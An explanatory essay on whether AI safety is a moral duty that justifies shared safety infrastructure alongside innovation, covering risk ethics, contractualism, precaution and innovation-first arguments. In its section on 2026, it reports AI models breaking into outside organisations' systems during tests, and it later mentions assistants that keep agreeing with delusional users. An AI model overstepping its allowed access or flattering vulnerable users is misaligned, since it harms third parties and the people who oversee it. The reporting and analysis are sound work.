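# Is AI safety a moral imperative that justifies building shared safety infrastructure alongside innovation?

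## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. It began as a branch of technical research, but governments, philosophers and AI companies now argue over it too, because the most capable models write software, browse the web and act on other people's computers with little supervision. The few companies that build these models are called frontier developers. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and each runs its own safety tests. People disagree about whether these companies also owe the public a shared set of safeguards, and whether they may keep building stronger models in the meantime.

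Anyone who holds that AI safety is a moral imperative that justifies building shared safety infrastructure alongside innovation is making three claims:

1. Making AI safe is a moral duty.
2. That duty justifies safety infrastructure that developers share.
3. Developers and governments can build this infrastructure while innovation continues.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. A company director may agree that she must make her products safe, but think her own engineers will do it better than a joint body. An economist with no opinion about duties may still favour a common reporting system because it costs less than letting every firm learn from its own accidents. Someone else may think the duty is real and the joint safeguards necessary, but expect the safeguards to take years and conclude that stronger models should wait.

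The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Moral argument is relevant to whether there is a duty. Whether sharing safety infrastructure works better than separate efforts depends largely on how companies behave when they compete. How much safeguards slow innovation depends on their cost and design.

### What a moral imperative requires

A moral imperative is a moral requirement that applies to people whatever their interests. A prudential reason comes from a person's or company's own interests. A developer that tests a model to avoid lawsuits or keep its customers has prudential reasons for testing, and often these are enough. But they no longer apply if testing stops serving those interests. If the people at risk are not customers and could never trace the harm to its source, skipping the test may be in the developer's interest, but a moral duty would still require it. The Stanford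 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* treats morality and prudence as separate "normative perspectives", which can support opposite conclusions about the same act.

Some philosophers doubt that any reason binds people regardless of what they care about. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motivations could lead them to do it, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses alongside its rivals. On Williams's account, an executive who cared nothing for strangers might have no reason to protect them unless fines or legal liability supplied one.

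How strong the duty is matters as much as whether it exists. The same entry gives an everyday example of competing reasons. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. Each is a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it has some weight but can be outweighed, and the weightier one decides. Likewise, a pro tanto duty always counts, but a stronger duty can outweigh it.

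The idea owes most to the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, who used the older phrase "prima facie duty". Ross was arguing partly against Immanuel Kant, who held that lying is always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross thought a person may lie to a would-be murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. There is still a moral reason not to lie, but saving the friend's life outweighs it.

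An *overriding* duty outweighs every consideration that conflicts with it, and very few duties seem to do that. According to *Weighing Reasons*, killing one innocent person to save two strangers is presumably wrong, but killing one to save a billion is presumably permissible. If even the prohibition on killing can be outweighed, someone who calls AI safety overriding has to show more than that safety is a moral matter.

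Moral rationalists hold that people must always do what morality requires, even when it conflicts with self-interest. Susan Wolf and Dale Dorsey are among the philosophers who deny this. Even if the rationalists are right, their view only ranks moral requirements above self-interest, without ranking moral duties against each other. A rationalist could still conclude that curing a disease two years sooner outweighs the duty to remove a small risk from the AI system that would help cure it.

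Ross thought the duty not to harm people generally weighs more than the duty to benefit them, "except when the evil is very substantially outweighed by the good". This somewhat favours caution, but a defender of fast AI progress could argue that the expected benefits are large enough for the exception to apply.

People can agree on a duty and still have to decide how much to spend on fulfilling it. Almost everyone agrees that a car maker must not sell cars with unreliable brakes. Suppose a better brake adds $200 to the price of each car. If it prevents one death for every 10,000 cars, each life saved costs $2 million, and many people would call the brake obligatory. If it prevents one death for every million cars, each life saved costs $200 million, and the same money would probably save more people if spent on street lighting or ambulances.

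The duty also doesn't settle who pays. Buyers could pay through the price, shareholders through lower profits, or taxpayers through a public testing laboratory; if nobody pays, pedestrians get hurt. "AI must be safe" likewise leaves open how much safety is required and at whose expense, and much of the argument about AI policy is about those two questions.

### Safety, infrastructure and innovation

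It is not obvious what "AI safety" covers, although *AI Safety* (2024) says the phrase comes across as "a no-brainer" because everyone would like AI to be safe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it narrowly, as an AI system's property of avoiding *unintended* harm when nobody is attacking or abusing the system. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much wider definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Those harms include biased decisions and lost privacy as well as catastrophes. They care about the boundary because it affects which research gets priority and which experts politicians listen to.

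The wide definition fits the question better, for a practical reason: people who investigate an AI incident rarely know beforehand what kind of harm they will find. It covers at least the following:

- accidents, as when a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose;
- misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a bank;
- loss of control, when a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it.

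The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that drew on more than 100 independent experts, divides the field a little differently. It places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and adds a class of systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Job losses count as harm under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but shared tests and audits are poorly suited to addressing unemployment, and the case for shared infrastructure rests mostly on accidents, misuse and loss of control.

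*Safety infrastructure* means the tools, institutions and rules that people use to find, prevent and respond to harm from AI systems. Examples include standard tests for dangerous abilities and systems for reporting incidents, so that companies can learn from each other's failures. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, listed incident reporting and coordinated transparency as the top priorities to build now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Outside auditors are another example. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement that gave investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to test transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

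Infrastructure is *shared* when many developers use it or pay for it together. A company's private testing team is safety infrastructure but not shared. The METR agreement is in between because the investigators come from outside, but one company arranged it and set its terms with them.

The economic concept of an externality helps explain why anyone would want to share safety infrastructure. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a developer sells an AI agent to a customer and the agent damages another company's network, that company bears a cost that the price didn't include. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts large externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

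A public good, such as street lighting or national defence, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety may be a public good, because a company that makes AI safer pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

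Not all shared safety infrastructure is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that ordinary infrastructure often fails the definition, since a toll gate can keep drivers off a road and traffic leaves less road for everyone else. A published AI test method meets the definition, because anyone can use it and their use leaves it intact for others. An incident database that only paying members can read is what economists call a club good. An auditor's time is scarcer, since a week spent at one company can't be spent at another. These differences affect who can reasonably be expected to pay, because members will often fund a club good without help, while a public good tends to need public money or compulsory contributions.

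*Innovation* also covers two things. One is creating new capabilities, as when a developer trains a model that can do what no earlier model could. The other is finding new uses for existing capabilities, as when a school or clinic finds a new use for a model that has been on sale for a year. A limit on training stronger models would leave most new uses alone, at least for a while. Requiring every clinic to get a permit before it uses any model would restrict new uses but largely leave the development of new capabilities alone.

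The distinction matters most outside the few countries that host frontier developers. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish nations that develop frontier AI from those that mainly use what others have built. For the latter, innovation largely means new uses, and insecure systems hinder it. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* makes this case, arguing that neglecting safety and security now would raise the later costs of cybercrime and attacks on critical infrastructure. The argument is plausible for new uses, but it has little bearing on whether safeguards slow the creation of new capabilities, the subject of most of the controversy.

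### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, also during tests (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Between the two disclosures, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

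Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signers start from the belief, common at the leading companies, that AI may soon automate AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signers argue that society may need more time, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

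Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An early version of the list had 1,171 names, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces a rough count in which signers made up about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, using LinkedIn figures for total staff. So the statement is good evidence of what many senior people feared, but weaker evidence of what AI workers in general think.

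The signers also agreed on less than the headlines suggested. They supported building a shared capacity to slow down, but left open whether and when to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

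In September, state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws concluded from the incidents that the question of how to protect the public had become "even more urgent" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

### The positions

Many people who put *innovation first* would grant a pro tanto duty to make AI safe. They would say that the duty to deliver the technology's benefits usually outweighs it, since people who die waiting for a cure are also victims. People in this camp tend to see shared safeguards as a source of delay, or as a tool that large companies can use against small ones.

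The position of *safeguards alongside progress* accepts all three claims. Wray (2026) takes this position in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, arguing that companies could keep innovating while they cooperate on safety standards, independent evaluations and risk reporting. Wray, who runs an AI governance advisory firm, thinks restricting AI's capabilities indiscriminately would be a mistake, and would rather limit what systems may do and how much autonomy they have.

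Those who want *safety before further progress* accept the duty but deny that safeguards can catch up with a technology that keeps advancing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, criticised *Pacing the Frontier* on these grounds. He wrote that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% while others put it above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

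## The argument that making AI safe is a moral duty

There are at least four arguments that making AI safe is a moral duty. The first is that it is wrong to expose people to danger. The second is that developers should act only in ways they could justify to each person their systems affect. The third is that humanity could lose a great deal, and the fourth is that companies that create a hazard and profit from it have a duty to reduce it. The arguments place the duty on different people, and some become much weaker if the risk is small.

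### Exposing other people to risk

Someone who throws a brick off a high building without checking the street has done wrong even if the brick hits nobody, because he exposed other people to a risk of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses a similar case to argue that a moral theory has to address risk-taking itself as well as its possible outcomes.

The argument about AI has two premises:

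1. People have a right that others not expose them to serious risk without their consent or an adequate justification.
2. Frontier developers expose people to serious risk without their consent.

Hugging Face, for instance, had not agreed to be a target when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. If both premises hold, developers must either reduce the risks they impose or be able to justify them.

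However, nearly every act imposes some risk on somebody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. In his tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so he couldn't just declare that small risks don't count. But if every risk counts, driving to work violates the rights of everyone the driver might hit.

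Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) make it worse by including the unforeseeable long-run effects of everyday actions. They argue that if the usual moral limits on doing harm also cover those effects, people should do as little as possible, which is absurd.

Requiring consent from everyone a technology puts at risk is impractical. A driver can't get the agreement of everyone the car might hit, and a rule that required it would let any resident stop anyone from driving. The same rule for AI would give each of the world's eight billion people a veto over every model.

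*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid paralysis. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, but this again raises Nozick's question of where to set it. The other is to let people infringe the right as long as they compensate those affected. Nozick himself used compensation in his defence of the minimal state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thought that people who enforce justice privately put their neighbours at enormous risk, so a dominant protection agency may stop them but must compensate them for what they lose.

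Compensation works reasonably well for stolen data or a day of lost business, but not for death. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests that, in some cases between these, it is wrong to impose a risk of repairable harm on a scale that nobody could realistically repair. If an AI agent corrupts one hospital's records, staff can probably restore them within a week, but if it corrupts the records of every hospital in a country, there may not be enough people who know how to restore them.

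The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the most convincing reply to the paralysis problem. He grants everyone a prima facie right, in Ross's sense, not to be exposed to risk. He argues that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but each also gets to drive, whereas the brick thrower gives the people below nothing in return. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also tries to take account of the rights of both the people who impose risks and those who bear them.

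Driving is a fair exchange partly because drivers must pass a test, maintain their brakes and carry insurance. Frontier AI looks less fair. A handful of companies impose the risk, and a farmer who has never used a chatbot imposes nothing comparable on them. The exchange could still be fair to him if AI benefits him, for example through better seeds or cheaper medicines. But a developer who relies on Hansson's reply must show that people like the farmer do gain, and that their risk is no larger than necessary. This duty is pro tanto, and it allows a great deal of AI development.

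### What developers could justify to each person

Contractualists ask whether the person imposing a risk could justify it to each person affected. According to T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version of the theory, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In practice this usually means comparing the strongest individual complaint on each side.

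Contractualists generally deny that many small complaints can add up to outweigh a large one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Contractualists would rescue him however many millions of people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

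A person whom an AI system might kill has a serious complaint against any principle that lets developers skip precautions. A developer's complaint about the cost of a routine test is much weaker, so the developer doesn't seem able to justify skipping the test to the person at risk.

But the system only *might* kill her, and contractualists disagree about how to weigh that risk. *Ex ante* contractualists judge it by each person's chances beforehand, while *ex post* contractualists judge it by what happens to people afterwards, even if nobody yet knows who they will be.

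Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. An ex post contractualist would choose the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die under the second, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

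*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains why Frick would choose the riskier vaccine. A guardian who cared only about one girl, Ann, would choose it too. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to Ann and the risky one 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so the doctors could tell each child that they had done what was best for that child. Scanlon took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick's work.

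Now suppose a developer wants to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, who could be anyone on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 100, so each of the world's 8 billion people would face about a 1 in 80 million chance of being killed.

To an ex ante contractualist, this is a tiny complaint. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death in effect values her life at $10 million, so avoiding the model's risk is worth about 13 cents to her. If the model saves her an hour of paperwork, she is better off with it. An ex ante contractualist could even let the developer impose the risk on people who get nothing from the model, because a user who would lose a valuable tool has a stronger complaint than anyone who faces 13 cents' worth of danger. Hansson would object that those people get a bad deal. Paying everyone on Earth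 13 cents would cost the developer about $1 billion.

An ex post contractualist must consider how the deaths would be distributed. Steuwer proposes ranking people by how badly they fare in each possible outcome, then discounting the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that this person, whoever it turns out to be, escapes harm. Each row below has 100 expected deaths.

| How the deaths would come | Each person's chance of death (ex ante) | Chance that the worst-off person dies (ex post) |
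|---|---|---|
| Separately, as in scattered medical errors | 1 in 80 million | almost certain |
| A million people at once | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| All 8 billion people at once | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 80 million |

If the deaths would come separately, somebody would almost certainly die, and that person's complaint gets nearly full weight. An ex post contractualist would then forbid the release unless somebody would suffer a comparable harm without the model. If a million people would die together, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody dies, so the worst-off person's complaint shrinks to a ten-thousandth of its full strength, though it is still 8,000 times as strong as the ex ante complaint. If everyone would die together, ex ante and ex post contractualists agree that the complaint is tiny.

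Steuwer makes the same point with the example of a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. He argues that ex post contractualists have to permit releasing it to save one man's leg, even though they would forbid releasing a hazard certain to kill one Californian. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to base AI safety on contractualism, because the objection gets weaker as the disaster gets bigger. Many people tend to object more to bigger disasters. The Stanford entry on risk describes a preference for a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies over a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The first option has twice as many expected deaths, but someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters could reasonably choose it.

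Curran (2025) applies contractualist reasoning to AI in *Longtermism and aggregation*. Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who must choose between paying for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients and funding AI security research. The research would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing 100 million people from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, which saves 50 lives in expectation. Curran thinks Arthur should pay for the treatment, because it is almost certain that nobody would die for lack of the research.

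Curran's case is about helping people, though, and Arthur did nothing to create the danger, unlike someone who releases a hazardous model. If Arthur had built the AI system himself, it would be much harder for him to call reducing its risks charity.

Frick accepts that contractualism must be supplemented by other principles in hard cases. Suppose a rescue team can save one trapped miner, or use the money to cut the risk of a fatal accident for 1,000 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save 20 lives in expectation. An ex ante contractualist must save the trapped miner, and Frick concedes that this "goes too far". Rüger objects that it is ad hoc to invoke total well-being whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer. That is a fair criticism of a moral theory, but a government deciding about AI doesn't have to rely on only one theory.

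Another, simpler reply is that the example used a very low probability. Soares says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20%. If that meant everyone died, each person would face at least a 1 in 50 chance of dying, which both ex ante and ex post contractualists would count as a very serious complaint. So the strength of the contractualist duty depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk is right.

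Some AI risks are not much like a lottery, because the victims are already determined. A medical model might recommend a fatal dose for anyone with a rare genetic variant. Releasing the model would kill those patients, even though nobody knows who they are. Steuwer would give them a full complaint, since their chance of death is already 100%. Frick would discount that complaint if identifying them would be impossible or too expensive.

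In Rüger's objection to Frick, a villain holds 26 hostages, each in a glass box. He will either shoot at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the woman inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets, though the hostages inside will be permanently scarred. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a better expected outcome when the villain shoots at the weak box (9.62 against 9.52 on Rüger's scale), so an ex ante contractualist must let the person in it die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a moral difference. If he is right, a developer can't weaken its future victims' complaints by not finding out who they are, and the duty to test a medical model is stronger than one would infer from each patient's tiny average risk.

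### The stakes for humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that inherited ethics was inadequate for modern technology. Older moral rules mostly covered dealings between people who lived near each other and at the same time, but modern technology can damage human life far into the future or end it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed a new basic duty to act only in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. He also thought that when forecasts disagree about matters this large, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

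The central premise of Jonas's argument is that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, because it isn't theirs to gamble with. The argument doesn't depend on adding up lives. He allowed an exception for a leader who risks everything to prevent an even greater evil, but not for one who does so to improve a tolerable life. By that standard, a promise of abundance couldn't justify a serious risk of extinction from AI, though a credible argument that humanity will perish without AI might.

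The philosophers Toby Ord, of Oxford, and Nick Bostrom, formerly of Oxford, also emphasise the future, but they rely more on arithmetic. They study existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Curran reports an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come, in expectation. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives. Anyone who accepts that estimate, and thinks that AI might cause extinction and that safety work makes this less likely, seems to have an enormous duty to support safety work.

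An obvious objection to this reasoning is that, if the stakes are large enough, a tiny probability can outweigh anything else, including the certain deaths of people alive now. Bostrom himself has illustrated the problem with a mugger who forgets his weapon and instead promises his victim, Pascal, a fantastic reward the next day in exchange for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a minute chance that he is honest seems to be worth the wallet. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets *fanaticism*. Fanaticism doesn't reliably favour safety either. Someone could say that there is a minute chance that faster AI progress will save humanity from an asteroid, and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" calculates that delaying technology also causes an enormous loss.

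One reply to the fanaticism objection is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. People buy house insurance against much less likely events. If Ord's figure is even roughly right, the argument hardly depends on future generations, because even a 2% chance that everyone alive today dies means 160 million expected deaths. The objection works against people who would spend a fortune to prevent a catastrophe they think has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

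How much a decision changes the risk also matters. Curran argues that Arthur's case for the research is weak because his donation can achieve so little, and that it would be weak even if the risk were high to begin with. A frontier developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model may be able to change the risk a lot. So her argument gives a donor more reason to hesitate than the developer.

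Jonas would instead refuse to multiply probabilities by stakes. But his rule about giving weight to the bad forecast has a problem like the mugger's. Unless somebody first decides which forecasts are credible, the rule favors the most frightening one, and judging credibility means using probabilities again.

It is also unclear whether people who will never exist if humanity dies out can have a complaint about extinction. Many contractualists think they can't. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) disagree in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, drawing on Derek Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for them than never existing. They suggest that future people may have a special kind of claim, which needn't be as strong as the claims of people alive now. People making AI policy can leave this question open, though, because extinction would also kill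 eight billion living people, whose claims nobody doubts.

### The duties of those who create the hazard

The duties described so far, not to impose risks and to prevent extinction, could fall on almost anyone, including a passer-by, a government or a software company. But a company that builds a hazardous product, knows more about it than anyone else and profits from it seems to have a special responsibility for it.

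Lange (2026) develops part of this idea in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee, who exercises judgment over interests central to another person's welfare when that person can't adequately protect themselves. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants often fit this description. They control how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users can't inspect its training or check that it works in their interests, and they come to rely on it over weeks or months. In his view, the relationship becomes fiduciary because the developer invites this reliance by designing the assistant to present itself as acting for the user.

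The developer therefore has four duties. *Loyalty* means not putting its commercial interests ahead of the user's. *Care* means using informed, competent judgment. *Good faith* limits the purposes for which the developer may change the assistant. *Candour* means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves.

A fiduciary can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests trust money in her own business has done wrong even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on a decision made under such a conflict of interest. Lange thinks a developer is in a similar position if it trains an assistant to keep users engaged when this isn't good for them. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must stop the conflict from influencing its decisions, and if that is impossible too, it must stop the activity.

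The duty of care includes a duty to find out whether a product is harming its users. Someone prone to delusions may get worse over weeks of conversations in which an assistant keeps agreeing with him. He may be unable to see this happening, but the developer could see the pattern in data from many users. According to Lange, a developer that could detect such harm breaches its duty by not looking, whatever it would have done with the information. He adds that outside reviewers should check any claim that monitoring would cost too much.

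Lange argues that developers owe fiduciary duties only to users, and mainly to those who use an assistant over an extended period. But the people most at risk from an AI agent that breaks into computer systems may never have used it, and loyalty to a user who wants to break in could make things worse for them. Lange does allow developers to change an assistant to prevent abuse and protect third parties, but his argument doesn't explain why they owe this to third parties.

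In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The English courts held that a person who brings something dangerous onto his land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if he was not careless. The mill owner was liable because he had introduced the danger for his own purposes, even though the neighbour hadn't relied on him or bought anything from him. An AI developer that tests a model's hacking abilities is in a similar moral position towards everyone connected to the internet, even if the law treats software differently.

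A developer might accept this and offer to pay for any damage, which is reasonable for small accidents. But at $10 million per life, damages for a disaster that killed a million people would be $10 trillion, far more than any developer could pay. A company that can't pay for the worst harm it might cause has to put much more effort into preventing it. Lange's duty to find out is also plausible here, since a person who keeps a tiger should check the fence without being asked.

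### Precaution when the evidence is incomplete

All these arguments are harder to apply because people don't know how large the risk is. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. As the Stanford entry on risk explains, international treaties and European law use the term for the fairly modest idea that authorities may, and often should, act against a danger to health or the environment when there are scientific grounds to suspect it but not enough evidence to prove it.

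Scientists and safety officials worry about different mistakes. Scientists try hard not to report an effect that doesn't exist, but an airline that suspects a serious engine defect should worry more about missing a real defect. It delays the flight, and if the engine turns out to be fine, the passengers have lost a few hours.

Another reason to act early on a new technology is the Collingridge dilemma, which Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) discuss in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. While a technology is new and easy to change, people can't foresee its problems, and by the time they can, changing it has become slow and expensive.

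Some advocates of precaution go further, and would forbid any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to this version of the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids action and inaction alike, because both carry risks. Suppose a regulator is considering an AI model that reads cancer scans. The model might miss tumours that a doctor would have found, but without it doctors might miss tumours that the model would have found, so the principle forbids both approving and blocking it. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

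This is a good objection to the strong version, and anyone who wants to halt AI development merely because nobody has proved it safe should be able to answer it. It is a much weaker objection to the legal version, which is only the claim that incomplete evidence is not a sufficient excuse for doing nothing.

Sunstein himself supported extra precaution against catastrophes, especially when their probabilities can't be reliably estimated. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) specified more exactly when a strict version applies. He argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, if some options could end unacceptably, and if they care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Frontier AI arguably meets the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, since a patient with an incurable disease cares very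 much about what AI might achieve. The precautionary case for restricting a model is therefore stronger if it only writes better advertisements than if it designs new medicines.

Other versions require proportionality. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, refers to "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidance, officials should match their measures to the level of protection they want, consider costs and benefits, and review the measures as evidence arrives. This approach is close to cost-benefit analysis, and critics may say it is the same thing, but officials who follow it can act before they have a reliable estimate of the probability of harm, and they have to keep looking for a better estimate.

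Engineers have long worked this way. They commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect, partly to guard against problems that nobody can assign a probability to.

### How strong the duty is, and whose it is

People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree about some safeguards. If a testing programme would halve the risk from the model with 100 expected deaths, it is worth up to $500 million at $10 million per life. It is worth up to $50 million if the risk is ten times smaller, and up to $5 billion if the risk is ten times larger. A programme that costs $20 million is therefore worth its cost in all three cases. Stopping development for five years might be worth its cost only if the risk is ten times larger, or not even then.

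People should also be a little suspicious of a confident low estimate. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts make mistakes, and that for everyone else the chance of such a mistake may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose a developer calculates that each person has a 1 in 80 million chance of death, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. That possibility alone gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which is 800 times the developer's figure. An outside check on the calculation could easily be worth more than another round of improvements to the model.

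The duty not to impose unjustified risk falls on everyone who builds or deploys AI, in proportion to the danger they create. Benefits can outweigh this duty if they are large enough and widely shared enough. Disagreement about the size of the risk affects how much a developer has to do, but a developer that has made no serious attempt to measure the risk can't claim to have justified it.

Contractualists can defend a strong duty to people who face a substantial chance of harm, or who are already bound to be harmed by a hidden flaw. They can defend only a weak duty to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe, unless they also give some weight to the total number of deaths. So someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 80 million should reach a quite different conclusion from someone who puts it at 1 in 50.

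The existential argument yields the strongest duty if its numbers are right, perhaps one that overrides nearly everything else, and it applies to governments and voters as well as developers. It is also the argument most sensitive to its numbers. If the chance of extinction is 2%, it is hard to think of a commercial benefit that would justify going ahead without strong safeguards. But at one in a billion, the argument depends on letting enormous stakes outweigh a tiny probability. The same reasoning would tell someone to hand their wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

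Developers' special responsibility depends least on estimates of risk. Companies and the people who run them bear this responsibility, which includes a duty to investigate even before anyone knows how dangerous a system is. A director who thinks her company's models are almost certainly harmless still has to find out whether she is right. If the tests support her, she has done much of what this duty requires, and it does not require her to stop building.

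## The argument that innovation is the more urgent duty

People who put innovation first point out that the world without advanced AI isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, most of them from ageing and disease. If AI could prevent some of those deaths, anyone who delays it has to answer for the people who die in the meantime. The argument has three premises:

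1. Capable AI will save many lives, for example by finding cures.
2. If it arrives later, people whom it would have saved will die first.
3. Those deaths matter as much as deaths that an AI accident causes.

It follows that nobody should delay AI unless the delay prevents at least as many deaths as it costs.

Many people will resist the third premise because, like Ross, they think it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. This distinction helps to defend a developer that holds back its own model, since at worst the developer fails to help. It is a weaker defense of a government that forbids the release, because the government stops someone else from helping, much as a person who keeps a lifeguard from swimming out to a drowning man does more than fail to rescue him.

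Deaths from delay are also easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people who would have lived if a cure had arrived two years earlier. If a medical model recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family can sue and newspapers can print the patient's name.

### Statements of the position

The philosopher Max More set out a general version of this view in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He argues that people who propose restrictions should bear the burden of proof, count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. More thinks widespread precaution would have denied people chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He adds that richer nations tend to be healthier, so rules that hold back growth can make people sicker.

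More doesn't oppose every restriction. He would consider one if the harm is severe and reasonably probable, as long as the restriction is proportionate to the harm and officials review it later.

Adam Thierer, who worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, turned a similar view into a rule for regulators and defended it in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. As the Mercatus Center summarises the rule, people may go ahead with an invention unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and can deal with any problems later. Thierer argues that if policymakers live in constant fear of the worst case, "the best-case scenarios never come about". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he applies the idea to AI. He grants that many mixed approaches exist, but thinks the crucial choice is whether the law starts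 closer to a red light or a green one.

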